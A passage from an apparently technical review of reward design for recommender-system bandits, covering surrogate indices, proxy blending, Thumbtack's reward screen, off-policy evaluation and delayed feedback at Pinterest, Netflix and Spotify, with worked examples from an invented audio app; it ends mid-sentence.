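Heavy use inflates almost every count of activity. Someone who scrolls past 200 images will probably click and save more than someone who sees 20, whatever they think of the images. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues faced this problem at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). They screened about a thousand candidate signals for those that were associated with future visits, could be observed during or soon after a session, and still predicted future visits once the model accounted for related signals.

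Wang and colleagues at Pinterest studied users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks, a jump that about 4 percent of these users made. They compared the amount of each behaviour with the user's own history. They also compared the number of actions per Pin seen with the user's usual rate, which controls for exposure.

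| Behaviour | Association with later activity, by amount | Association with later activity, per Pin seen |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Pins | positive | negative |
| Light engagement with many topics | positive | negative |
| Use of many parts of the site | positive | negative |
| Variety of Pins from which the user starts exploring | positive | negative |
| Saves | positive | positive |
| Deep engagement with many topics | positive | positive |
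| Exploring from one Pin to related Pins | positive | positive |

More clicks can be a bad sign. For example, a hypothetical user who normally clicks on 4 of 20 Pins clicks on 10 of 200 today. The number of clicks has more than doubled, but the click rate has fallen from 20 to 5 percent, perhaps because the user is looking through a lot of material and not finding much.

The rate per Pin can mislead too. How many Pins people see depends partly on how much they like them, so dividing by that number can make a long and enjoyable session look bad. Similarly, users in the Google study who became frequent visitors consumed more topics in total but fewer per item. The safest candidates are signals with the same sign under both measures, such as saves.

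Pinterest built three kinds of reward from this analysis. The first gives a recommendation credit for valuable actions later in the session, and less credit the later they come:

R = Σ_i γ^(i−1) r_i,

where r_i is the value of the action at step i after the recommendation and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.8 and the user makes saves worth 1 each at steps 1 and 4, the recommendation earns 1 + 0.8³, or about 1.51. Another reward penalises Pins that users open and abandon almost immediately. The last doubles the training weight of examples in which a user engages with a Pin unlike anything in their established interests.

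Pinterest tested each reward on its home feed for three to four weeks, on 1.5 percent of traffic. Credit for later downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions by 0.36 percent and weekly active users by about 0.1 percent. The reward for new interests raised successful sessions by 0.1 percent and saves by 0.42 percent. The gains are small, and a single search or click is enough for a session to count as successful. A month is also a short time to measure retention. But the rewards also worked in notifications, where weekly active users rose by about 0.11 percent, so the home feed result was probably not due to chance.

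Pinterest's penalty for abandoned Pins initially applied to any visit to a Pin that lasted less than one second and led to no further action. Overall home feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed falling engagement and retention among less active users. The cutoff suited regular users, while for less active users the chance of a later action already rose at around half a second, so the penalty covered some of their normal browsing. With a half-second cutoff for less active users, successful sessions rose by 0.16 percent, and daily and weekly use trended upwards in both groups.

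### From signals to a surrogate index

Screening identifies promising signals but doesn't estimate their value. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index to do that. It combines two datasets. The historical one contains both the early signals and the long-term outcome, and need not come from an experiment. The other comes from a short experiment that records the early signals but ends before anyone can observe the long-term outcome.

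Let S stand for a user's early signals, X for characteristics such as country or past activity, and Y for the long-term outcome. W is 1 for users who get the new version of the product and 0 for the others. The team uses the historical data to estimate

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average long-term outcome among users with those signals and characteristics. That is the index. The team then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups:

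Estimated long-term effect = E[h(S, X) | W = 1] − E[h(S, X) | W = 0].

In the linear version, the estimated long-term effect is a weighted sum of the effects on the signals, with a fixed weight for each signal.

For the invented app, suppose a finished item is worth 1 active day and a click is worth −0.1. The podcast series has a finish rate of 0.12 and a click rate of 0.18, so its index is 0.12 − 0.018 = 0.102, close to its true effect of 0.10 days. The index is 0.02 for the viral clip (true effect 0.02), 0.068 for the local album (0.06) and 0.075 for the new-artist playlist (0.075). Clicks have a negative weight because the index already counts finishes, so extra clicks are mostly on items that people gave up on. The team could also use these weights as the bandit's reward, with −0.1 for a click and +1 for a finish, and each arm's average reward would then equal its index.

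### Where the assumptions fail

Even with a randomised experiment, the index gives the right answer only under strong assumptions. Sigerson and colleagues report that many experts at a workshop doubted that these assumptions held for their own platforms.

One assumption, called surrogacy or full mediation, is that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the signals in the index. It fails if a notification annoys people without changing what they click on this week. It also fails for most product launches, because a new ranking algorithm stays in place after the test and keeps affecting users in ways the early signals can't capture.

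The signals and the outcome must also have no hidden common causes in the historical data. On a media platform, people with more free time use the app more this week and are also more likely to still be there in six months, even if this week's use has no effect on whether they stay. Researchers used data from Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment to compare several observational methods with the experimental results. Even with rich controls, the observational estimates of long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

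Finally, the relationship between signals and outcome has to be the same in the experiment as in the historical data. Participants thought that an index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking experiments, and that indexes also go out of date. One gave the example of a team that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60, and then sends everybody a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 engagement, but in a way that has little to do with why it used to predict day-60 engagement. This is a particular danger for a bandit, which searches for whatever raises its reward.

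Noise in the signals adds a further bias. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that what really drives the long-term outcome is a hidden state such as satisfaction, and that clicks and minutes are only noisy measurements of it. In the simplest case there is one hidden state with variance σ_S² and k proxies, each with independent noise of variance σ_E². An ordinary regression then recovers only a fraction of the true effect:

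k σ_S² / (k σ_S² + σ_E²).

If the noise in each proxy has four times the variance of the hidden state, one proxy recovers 20 percent of the effect, four recover 50 percent and sixteen recover 80 percent. More proxies help because their errors average out. They help less if the errors are correlated, as they probably are for clicks and plays in the same session.

Keeping only the few proxies that look strongest is therefore a mistake. In simulations with many hidden states and many proxies, Lal and colleagues found that this approach often missed the true effect by more than 30 to 40 percent. Ridge regression, which keeps every proxy but shrinks the weights towards zero, did much better. They also tried ridge regression on nine years of follow-up data from a 1980s job assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. The estimate of the programme's effect on employment in the final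 year improved as they added more quarters and more kinds of data.

But an index with hundreds of inputs is hard to explain. According to Sigerson and colleagues, decision-makers want to know why an index moved, and lose trust in it if nobody can tell them. Participants generally preferred simple indices for this reason. The statistical argument for many proxies is good, but the team also has to notice when an input becomes unreliable, which is easier with five inputs than with five hundred.

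Estimates from a surrogate index can also look more certain than they are. The index usually predicts only a small part of the variation between users, so it varies less than the real outcome and gives narrower confidence intervals. Those intervals account for sampling error but not for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

A biased index can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop had found that effects on their observational indices were highly correlated with effects on the long-term outcome. In the invented app, suppose confounding gives clicks a weight of +0.3 when the right value is −0.1. The index for the viral clip rises to 0.14 days, seven times its true effect. But the index for the podcast series rises to 0.174, so a bandit with this reward would still correctly choose the podcast. It would choose the wrong arm if the click weight rose above about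 0.58, and the team could not discover that from the historical data.

### Learning the weights from past experiments

Past experiments can provide weights that aren't confounded by free time, because random assignment balances free time between the groups, apart from chance differences. Each variant in an experiment gives one data point, made up of its estimated effects on the early signals and on the long-term outcome. The team then looks for the weights that best predict the long-term effects from the early ones. Workshop participants broadly agreed that this is better than using observational data whenever a company can do it.

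Most teams have run too few long experiments to estimate the weights. A team needs at least as many experiments as there are weights, and far more for precise estimates. The experiments also have to resemble the changes the team wants to evaluate.

Even with plenty of experiments, a simple regression gives the wrong weights if most effects are small. Suppose a company runs many tests of changes that do nothing. In one test, the treatment group happens to get slightly more keen users, so clicks and active days both look higher. In the next, the control group gets more of them and both look lower. Across the tests, the estimated effects on clicks and active days rise and fall together, so clicks appear to be a good proxy for active days even though none of the changes had any effect. This problem is called correlated measurement error. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating it by randomly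 reshuffling the group labels in a real experiment, which produces the same spurious pattern.

The size of the bias follows from a model in Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*. Let σ_P² be the variance of true effects on the proxy across experiments, and σ_PY their covariance with true effects on the north star. Let ω_P and ω_PY be the matching variance and covariance between individual users, and n the number of users per group. With many experiments, the regression slope approaches

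(σ_PY + 2ω_PY/n) / (σ_P² + 2ω_P/n).

Chou's simulation uses σ_P² = 1, σ_PY = 0.08, ω_P = 25 and ω_PY = 8. The correct slope is 0.08. With 1,000 users per group, the regression gives 0.091, a tolerable error. If the true effects were a tenth as large, it would give 0.28, more than three times the correct value. That is close to 0.32, the slope between the two metrics among individual users, so the team would have collected experiments and still got nearly the same answer as from observational data.

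Running larger experiments reduces this bias, but running more of the same size doesn't remove it. A team can also estimate the shared noise from user-level data and subtract it, as Netflix has done, or randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves and compare effects on the proxy in one half with effects on the north star in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are independent. Using only the experiments with the strongest effects also helps, but the estimate then relies on unusual cases. A team that only needs good launch decisions can skip the causal question and use past experiments to check which decision rule would have produced the best north-star results.

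### Blending a proxy with the north star

Often a company can observe the north star by the end of a test, but too noisily to rely on. It might see an encouraging rise in clicks and a slight, insignificant fall in retention. Chou, who works at Netflix, proposes a rule for such cases that combines the two estimated effects into one score:

Z = a × (estimated effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (estimated effect on north star).

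The company launches the change if Z is significantly greater than zero. The weights a and 1 − a are the ones that bring the greatest expected gain in the north star. For tests above a minimum size, they are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ,

rescaled to add up to 1. Here Σ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects across experiments, and Ω contains those of individual users' metrics. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the north star, z is the threshold for statistical significance, and n is the number of users per group. The company estimates Σ from past experiments, so it needs the corrections described above.

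Chou's simulation has

Σ = [1, 0.08; 0.08, 0.01], Ω = [25, 8; 8, 16], Γ = (0.08, 0.01), z = 1.645,

where the proxy comes first and a semicolon separates the rows. With 1,000 users per group, (1 + z²) × 2/n is about 0.00741. Multiplying Ω by this number and adding Σ gives approximately

[1.185, 0.139; 0.139, 0.129].

Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by Γ gives a vector proportional to (0.00889, 0.00071), so the proxy's weight is 0.00889/0.00960, or about 93 percent. With 20,000 users per group, the matrix is [1.009, 0.083; 0.083, 0.016] and the result is proportional to (0.00044, 0.00346), so the proxy's weight is about 11 percent.

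The proxy's weight falls because a larger test measures the north star more precisely. In this simulation, true effects on the north star have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 users per group, the standard error of the estimated effect is √(2 × 16/1,000), or 0.18, so the estimate is mostly noise. The proxy's standard error is 0.22, which is small compared with the standard deviation of its true effects, 1. With 20,000 users per group, the north star's standard error is only 0.04. If n were infinite, the noise term would disappear and the formula would put all the weight on the north star.

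The percentages depend on the units of the two metrics, so a low weight does not mean that the proxy hardly matters. True effects on the proxy here are typically ten times as large as those on the north star, so even with a weight of 11 percent, the proxy accounts for slightly more of the variation in Z than the north star does.

The blend also reduces a problem with relying on a proxy alone. If a change raises clicks but has no effect on the north star, a larger test is more likely to detect the rise in clicks and lead to a pointless launch. In Chou's simulations, false positives under the proxy-only rule increased with test size unless the proxy was perfect.

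Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 variants, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60 percent of variants had a significant effect on clicks and about 25 percent on plays. At the median size of 5 million users per group, the best blend of the two metrics put 52 percent of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million it used clicks alone, and at 25 million it put roughly 90 percent on plays. At every size, the estimated gain in plays was higher with the blend than with plays alone, and at least as high as with clicks alone. Plays are also only a proxy for whether members stay, so the analysis doesn't show that the blend improves retention.

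Chou's rule is for deciding whether to launch a change after an experiment. It doesn't provide a reward for training a bandit, which has to score each recommendation as it goes, before the average effect on millions of users can be measured. A team could use the rule to judge an A/B test between two bandits with different rewards, but the team would still have to design those rewards.

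## Testing a candidate reward before launch

A live test of a new reward takes weeks, and if the reward is bad, users get worse recommendations in the meantime. A team can reject some bad candidates beforehand with data it already has. In August 2026, Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack published a screen for this purpose, with five steps to take in order:

1. Alignment: would choosing arms by this reward also raise the north star?
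2. Need for personalisation: would a contextual bandit beat showing everyone the same arm?
3. Learnability: could the bandit find the best arms from this reward, and how quickly?
4. Sound off-policy estimates: does the log really support the improvement that the team expects?
5. Delay budget: when will the team be able to trust the results of a live test?

The individual checks are older, and the new part is mostly their combination. The checks require a log of arms chosen at random with known probabilities, and the north star outcomes of those choices must already be known. A reward that passes still needs a live test.

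### The surrogate paradox

Patients with irregular heartbeats called ventricular arrhythmias are more likely to die of heart disease. A drug that reduced these arrhythmias was therefore approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse.

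They describe three ways this can happen. First, the treatment may affect the outcome other than through the proxy. Second, something else, such as free time, may affect both the proxy and the outcome. Either problem can also make a surrogate index misleading. Third, the treatment may improve the proxy for some people but affect the outcome for others. For example, one group might click on more clips while another gets tired of seeing them.

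*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the proxy must go with better outcomes, and the treatment must not make high values of the proxy less likely. Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who got the treatment must also do at least as well as those who did not. A correlation between clicks and active days tests only the first condition. Clickbait violates the last, because someone who clicked on a misleading clip is probably worse off than someone who clicked on a good podcast.

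### Comparing arms instead of users

Suppose half the listeners in the invented audio app are keen and half are casual. Keen listeners are active on about 40 of the 60 days and click on 50 percent of the viral clips they see. Casual listeners are active on about 10 days and click on 10 percent. For the podcast series, the click rates are 30 percent for keen listeners and 6 percent for casual ones. These figures average to the 0.30 and 0.18 in the earlier table. Whichever arm the app shows, keen listeners click more and are active on more days, so clicks and active days are positively correlated across users. But switching everyone from the podcast to the clip raises clicks and lowers active days.

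Lee and colleagues therefore compare arms, since random assignment gives each arm about the same mix of keen and casual listeners. The team ranks the arms by average reward and again by average north star outcome, and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of arms and d is the difference between an arm's two ranks. It is +1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

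| Arm (invented example) | Rank by active days | Rank by clicks | Rank by finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, viral clip | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B, podcast series | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C, local album | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D, new-artist playlist | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For clicks, the rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so Σ d² is 12 and ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2, which fails the alignment step. For finishes, every difference is zero, so ρ = +1.0, which passes.

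Lee and colleagues tested this check on simulated data with the paradox built in. The arms' true success rates were evenly spaced from 0.10 to 0.30, and the reward gave the biggest bonus to the worst arm. The reward's correlation with the north star was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across arms. A policy that maximised the reward always chose the worst arm, so its success rate was 0.10, half the 0.20 that random choices would achieve. When they reversed the bonuses to favour the best arm, the correlation across arms rose to +1.0, but the correlation across users barely changed, at +0.80. The correlation across users therefore could not distinguish a reward that favours the best arm from one that favours the worst.

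### How far to trust the arm-level test

With four arms, the test is weak evidence. Four arms can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a signal unrelated to active days would still score +1.0 about 4 percent of the time. If a team tried ten such signals independently, the chance of at least one scoring +1.0 would be 35 percent. An unrelated signal would also score −0.2 or lower in 11 of the 24 orders, so the result for clicks is hardly surprising either.

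These calculations also assume the team knows each arm's true average. If listeners are split between 40 and 10 active days, the standard deviation is about 15 days. The podcast and the playlist differ by only 0.025 days, so the team would need about 2.9 million listeners per arm for that difference to be two standard errors.

Small samples also bias the test towards passing, because of the same correlated measurement error that affects weights learned from past experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric in 96 treatment-control comparisons at Netflix. The slope between the two sets of effects was about 50 percent steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. A negative result across arms is therefore more convincing than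 a positive one when the proxy and the north star are positively correlated across users. Splitting the users into random halves, as with past experiments, removes this bias.

More arms would help, but the rank correlation counts every arm equally, while a bandit mostly ends up showing the arm with the highest reward. A reward that ranks the worst arm first and all the others in the right order has ρ = 1 − 6/(K + 1), where K is the number of arms. That is −0.2 with four arms, the same as for clicks, but +0.45 with ten. The team should therefore also check which arm the reward ranks first.

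Lee and colleagues used public data to show that a misaligned reward can pass testing. Their dataset records the forest cover type at many sites, along with 54 geographic features. They treated the seven cover types as arms and counted a choice as a success if it was the correct type. The proxy was a classifier's confidence in each type. They then trained the classifier with more and more weight on rare types, a common remedy for unbalanced data.

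With no extra weight, choosing the type with the highest confidence was 50 percent more accurate than always choosing the best single type, and the arm-level correlation was +1.0. With the most extra weight, it was 83 percent less accurate and the correlation was −0.82. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the arm-level correlation turned negative while the user-level one was still positive. But at an intermediate weight, the policy was already 27 percent worse than the best single type while both correlations were still positive (the arm-level one was +0.21), so checking that either was positive would not have prevented the launch.

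They recommend rejecting a reward if the arm-level correlation is clearly negative and running a live test otherwise. They set no numerical threshold, because one would be falsely precise with so few arms.

A reward can also be aligned on average but misaligned for some groups. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) simulated 30 tests on data from a short-video app. Early clicks and the long-term outcome moved in the same direction in 97 percent of tests, but in 68 percent of comparisons, clicks within one group of users moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term outcome. The dataset has only about 7,200 users, so chance may explain much of this disagreement.

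Correlations across users are still useful for making a shortlist. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando. Proxies that correlated more strongly with the north star across customers also tended to agree with it better across experiments (rank correlation 0.65). Removing the shared noise therefore made the ranking of proxies worse. In simulations based on the same experiments, the uncorrected method ordered 82 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for the most aggressive correction. A team that needs accurate weights should still correct for shared noise, but a team choosing among many proxies with a few hundred experiments may do better without the correction. A high ranking doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy will move in the same direction as the north star.

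### Whether different users need different arms

In the second step, the team compares a policy that gives everyone the same arm, a bandit that ignores context, and a contextual bandit. If the simpler policies do as well as the contextual bandit, it fails this step, and the team can avoid building and maintaining it.

*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024), by Anya Shchetkina and Ron Berman, explains that differences in how users respond justify personalisation only when there are crossovers, where one arm is better for some people and another is better for others. If keen listeners gain more from every arm than casual listeners, but both gain most from the podcast, everyone should get the podcast. The invented app has no crossovers by assumption, so its team only needs to find the best arm.

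Lee and colleagues simulated a case with strong crossovers, in which each of five kinds of user had a different best arm. The success rate was 0.40 for a user's best arm and 0.15 for the others. Giving every user the same arm yields an average success rate of 0.20, so matching each user to their best arm doubles it.

In a simulation with no differences between users, a contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6 percent with five arms, because it chose the generally better arms more often. In 31 percent of runs, the arm that looked best in the training data was not the best in the later data. When this happens, a contextual policy that spreads its choices over several arms can beat the single arm the team would have chosen, even without matching arms to users.

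A contextual policy can therefore pass this step even if personalisation adds no value. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues use a model to predict the best arm for each user and estimate how much those choices would improve on the best single arm. The estimated improvement was large in the simulation with crossovers and zero or slightly negative in the one without.

### How quickly the bandit can learn

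The third step starts with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether some arms tend to get higher rewards than others. This test can miss differences between arms within groups of users, which a contextual bandit needs. In the simulation with five kinds of user, it found no difference between arms (p = 0.75) because each arm was best for a fifth of the users. A reward fails this step only if it also does not differ between arms within particular groups of users, or if the team observes it too rarely for the bandit to learn in the time available.

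To measure learning speed, the team replays the log to a simulated bandit. At each event, the bandit chooses an arm. If the log has the same arm, the bandit receives the logged reward and updates its estimates. Otherwise, the replay skips the event. With five equally likely arms, about four fifths of the log goes unused. The curves are noisy, so Lee and colleagues use them only to see which reward leads to faster learning.

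One study compared two rewards that favoured the same arms but differed in how often the bandit could observe them. The dense reward was observable every time and the sparse one 10 percent of the time. Training on the whole log at once produced the best policy with either reward, so their estimated values were tied. In the replay, the policy trained on the dense reward was 50 percentage points ahead early on. On the forest data, the dense reward led to an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.14 for random choices, and the sparse reward lagged throughout. The dense reward also did better in a simulator built by other researchers. After 18,000 rounds, the policy trained on it had achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with less than two fifths for the sparse reward.

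Guinet, Amin and Jaillet (2023), in *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship*, provide a theory of this slowdown. If the bandit observes the reward of arm a with probability p_a, the problem is about as hard as one with

d_eff = Σ_a 1/p_a

arms and no missing rewards. Four arms with rewards observed 10 percent of the time behave like 40 arms. The general upper bound on regret grows with the square root of this number, so it is about 3.2 times as high as with complete observation. If the only reward were a survey answer and 2 percent of users responded, four arms would behave like 200. This theory is about missing rewards. A reward that is nearly always zero can also slow learning, but the bandit does observe the zeros and they contain some information.

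Alignment and noise can pull in opposite directions. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, applied the following measure of a proxy's quality to 307 A/B tests of a recommender system at Google:

quality = (correlation of true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the proxy).

Suppose one proxy has a correlation of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8, and a second has a correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.44. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.50, so the second is better. With ten times as many users, the noise ratios fall to a tenth, the qualities become 0.67 and 0.59, and the first is better. This measure is for launch decisions, but a bandit with little traffic faces a similar trade-off between correlation and noise.

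Passing the third step shows only that the bandit can learn to raise the reward. In the invented app, clicks are more common than finishes, so a bandit might well learn faster from clicks. But it would learn to show the viral clip.

### When a narrow interval is wrong

To compare candidate rewards offline, a team can train one policy per reward on the earlier part of the log, then use the later part to estimate each policy's effect on the north star. The two parts have to be separate because, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out, the standard estimates are unbiased only if the policy does not depend on the data used to evaluate it.

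Inverse propensity weighting, the correction given in the first section, is unbiased but noisy. The direct method trains a model q̂(x, a) to predict the outcome of each arm in each context, then averages the predictions for the arms the new policy would choose. Its estimates vary much less, but they can be biased if the model is wrong.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two:

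V_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ_t [ q̂(x_t, π(x_t)) + 1{a_t = π(x_t)} (r_t − q̂(x_t, a_t)) / p_t ].

The first term is the model's prediction. The second corrects that prediction when the logged arm is the one the new policy would have chosen, because 1{…} equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias depends on the product of the model's error and the error in the probabilities, so if the probabilities are right, even a bad model causes no bias, though a good one reduces the noise.

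Suppose the invented app has shown each arm with probability 1/4 for 10,000 rounds, and the team wants to know what the finish rate would be if the app always showed the podcast. The true rate is 0.12. Suppose also that the model ignores the arm and always predicts the overall finish rate, 0.085. The direct method then gives 0.085, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.080 to 0.090. Inverse propensity weighting gives about 0.12, with an interval of roughly 0.107 to 0.133. The doubly robust estimate starts at 0.085 and adds four times the prediction error in each podcast round, averaged over all rounds. Podcast rounds are a quarter of the total, so the average correction is 0.12 − 0.085 = 0.035, which brings the estimate to 0.12. Its interval is slightly narrower than that of inverse propensity weighting.

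The direct method's interval is the narrowest of the three and the only one that excludes the true value. With a million rounds, it would shrink to about 0.0845 to 0.0855 and still exclude the true value, because it reflects chance variation in the data but not error in the model. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, warn that the size of that error is hard to estimate from the data.

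Logs released from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN cover clothing recommendations made by both a random policy and a Thompson sampling bandit. Researchers can therefore estimate the bandit's click rate from the random policy's log and compare the estimate with the rate the bandit actually achieved. Lee and colleagues did this with a sample of about 10,000 impressions. The direct method's interval, 0.00438 to 0.00474, excluded the true click rate of 0.00420. The intervals from inverse propensity weighting and the standard doubly robust method included the true rate but were about 0.008 wide, almost twice the rate itself. On the forest data, the direct method's interval, 0.679 to 0.688, also excluded the true value of 0.729.

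Bootstrapping, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the log, doesn't solve this problem, because each resample can have the same bias. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) finds that bootstrapped intervals are much less likely to contain the true value when the estimate at their centre is inaccurate. Lee and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of using a normal interval for the mean of the resampled estimates. That interval gets narrower as the computer draws more resamples, even though the log has not grown. The team should instead use the middle 95 percent of the resampled estimates.

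A candidate fails the fourth step if its correct interval includes zero improvement. A good reward can fail this way because the log may be too small to detect a modest gain. Even a precise estimate describes a fixed policy on past traffic, so it can't show how fast a new bandit would learn.

### How long to wait

The final step estimates how long a live test needs:

time to a trustworthy result ≈ reward delay + time to collect enough updates + time for the north star to arrive.

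If the invented app uses finishes within one day as its reward and needs 14 days of updates, the team should expect to wait 75 days: 1 for the reward to arrive, 14 for the updates and 60 to measure active days. More traffic shortens only the 14 days of updates. A plan to judge active days after a month would fail this step.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, a bandit with a reward delay of 7 days learned nothing for the first 7 days and then followed the usual learning curve a week late. With a delay of 14 days, it had still not settled on a good policy after 60 days. Simulating rewards on a realistic schedule doesn't improve the reward itself. These simulations also treat the delay as fixed, whereas other methods model it.

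### Two push-notification tests at Thumbtack

Lee and colleagues applied the screen to a test of about five push notifications, which Thumbtack had sent at random with roughly equal probability. The north star metric was conversion within 30 days. The bandit's existing reward, a same-day signal, was positively correlated with conversion across users, but the correlation across messages was about −0.8, so the reward tended to favour messages with lower conversion. When they measured the signal over a longer period, the correlation across messages became positive.

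With five arms, a meaningless signal would score −0.8 or lower about 7 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues describe the case as an anecdote, but they still recommended dropping the same-day reward, which seems sensible because a longer window was available. With correct intervals, none of the candidate rewards led to a policy significantly better than the one already in use.

Thumbtack then ran a new test with five messages and a reward chosen with the screen. It made 10 percent of choices at random so that Lee and colleagues could replay other rewards on that part of the log. A one-day reward would have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, as the screen had predicted. Adding a signal based on app sessions roughly tripled the share of users with a non-zero reward but did not change which messages the policy chose.

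But the test found no overall business improvement. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages rather than the reward. In the segment that produced most conversions, the five messages differed by no more than chance would predict, and no reward can help a bandit choose between options that work equally well. In the one segment where the messages clearly differed, the policy did 43 percent better than random assignment, though this finding was exploratory.

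Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence for the screen. If the messages were nearly equivalent, their ranking after 25 days was mostly noise, so the apparent failure of the one-day reward proves little. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they did not run the decisive experiment, which would randomly assign users to a bandit with either the screened or the original reward.

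## Learning when the real outcome arrives weeks later

The team behind the hypothetical audio app can't measure how a recommendation affects active days until 60 days later. They can wait for that measurement and learn slowly, or train the bandit on a metric available sooner and risk learning the wrong thing. They can use Lee and colleagues' delay budget to work out how long the wait will be, but not to shorten it.

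Suppose the app fills its slot 1,000 times a day. If the team waits for the real outcome, the bandit has nothing to learn from for 60 days and shows the four arms equally often. Based on the earlier table, an average showing then adds 0.064 active days, compared with 0.10 for the podcast series, so the app loses about 2,200 active days before the first outcomes arrive. If the team rewards clicks instead, the bandit soon settles on the viral clip, and the app loses 0.08 active days per showing, or 4,800 over the same 60 days. The loss continues afterwards because more click data won't correct the bandit's choice.

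Waiting is better here, but only because the arms stay the same. If the app replaced them every month, a bandit that waited 60 days would learn about each arm only after the app had removed it. New podcasts and newly released series pose this problem constantly.

### Predicting the missing feedback

At Netflix, Pan and colleagues define the reward by what a member eventually does with a title, such as finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. For each training example, a separate model predicts the feedback that hasn't arrived yet from the feedback received so far and other information available by then. The reward formula uses observed values where they exist and predicted values elsewhere, so Netflix can update its policy soon after a recommendation. The predictions improve as more feedback comes in.

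For example, a listener in the audio app might be two episodes into an eight-part series after three days. If the model predicts a 0.3 probability that they will finish, the training example gets a reward of 0.3. If they have reached episode six a week later and the prediction has risen to 0.8, the reward becomes 0.8. Once they finish the series, the reward becomes 1.

Counting missing feedback as zero is simpler, but it penalises items whose feedback arrives slowly. Suppose only a third of the people who will finish the podcast series do so within a week, while those who finish any of the other three options do so on the first day. After a week, the podcast's recorded finish rate is 0.04 instead of 0.12, which puts it in last place, behind the viral clip at 0.05. An accurate model would give the 96 percent of showings without a recorded finish an average finish probability of about 0.083,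 which adds 0.08 to the recorded rate and restores the podcast to first place.

Pan and colleagues argue that a reward is easier to reason about when it refers directly to delayed feedback, such as a thumbs-up. They accept that the team could write the same reward in terms of observed feedback alone, since the predictions are computed from it. But the model that predicts a thumbs-up may be a complex neural network that takes in all of a member's early viewing, and a reward written in terms of those viewing patterns would be very hard to interpret. Using predictions lets the team decide how much a thumbs-up should count separately from how likely one is, and later check the predictions against the thumbs-ups that arrive. Predictions can also correct for biases in how members give feedback.

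This method deals with the delay but doesn't improve the reward itself. Pan and colleagues often find that an improved model does better on offline metrics but leaves long-term satisfaction unchanged or lowers it in an A/B test, usually because the proxy reward is not fully aligned with satisfaction. In addition, a bandit that treats predicted outcomes as real observations will be too confident about new titles and explore them too little.

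### Learning from a 60-day trace

*Impatient Bandits* addresses this second problem by tracking how uncertain its predictions are. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues published the first version as a conference paper in 2023, and Zhang and four co-authors published the full version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They developed the method for Spotify to recommend newly released podcasts based on how many days people would listen to them over two months.

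Each user's data is a sequence of 60 zeros and ones that records whether they listened to the show on each day after discovering it. After ten days, the system has only the first ten entries. Zhang calls this progressive feedback, to distinguish it from the usual model of delayed feedback, in which the algorithm learns nothing until the full reward arrives.

The model describes each show by a mean trace, θ_a, which gives the share of its new listeners who listen on each of the 60 days. Before anyone has tried the show, the model assumes

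θ_a ~ N(μ, Σ),

where N stands for a normal distribution. The average trace of past shows is μ, and Σ describes how shows differ from it, including how well a strong first week predicts a strong second month. Each user's trace is a noisy copy of the show's mean trace:

Y_u ~ N(θ_a, V),

where V describes how users of the same show differ. The system estimates μ, Σ and V from older shows with complete traces, and can do so separately for categories such as comedy and news. A normal distribution is a poor description of zeros and ones. McDonald and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the model only has to estimate averages over many users, and those are approximately normal.

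Suppose n users have tried a show and the system has seen the same early days, E, for all of them, with an average trace of ȳ_E. The standard rule for normal distributions then updates the estimate for all 60 days, including those that no user has reached:

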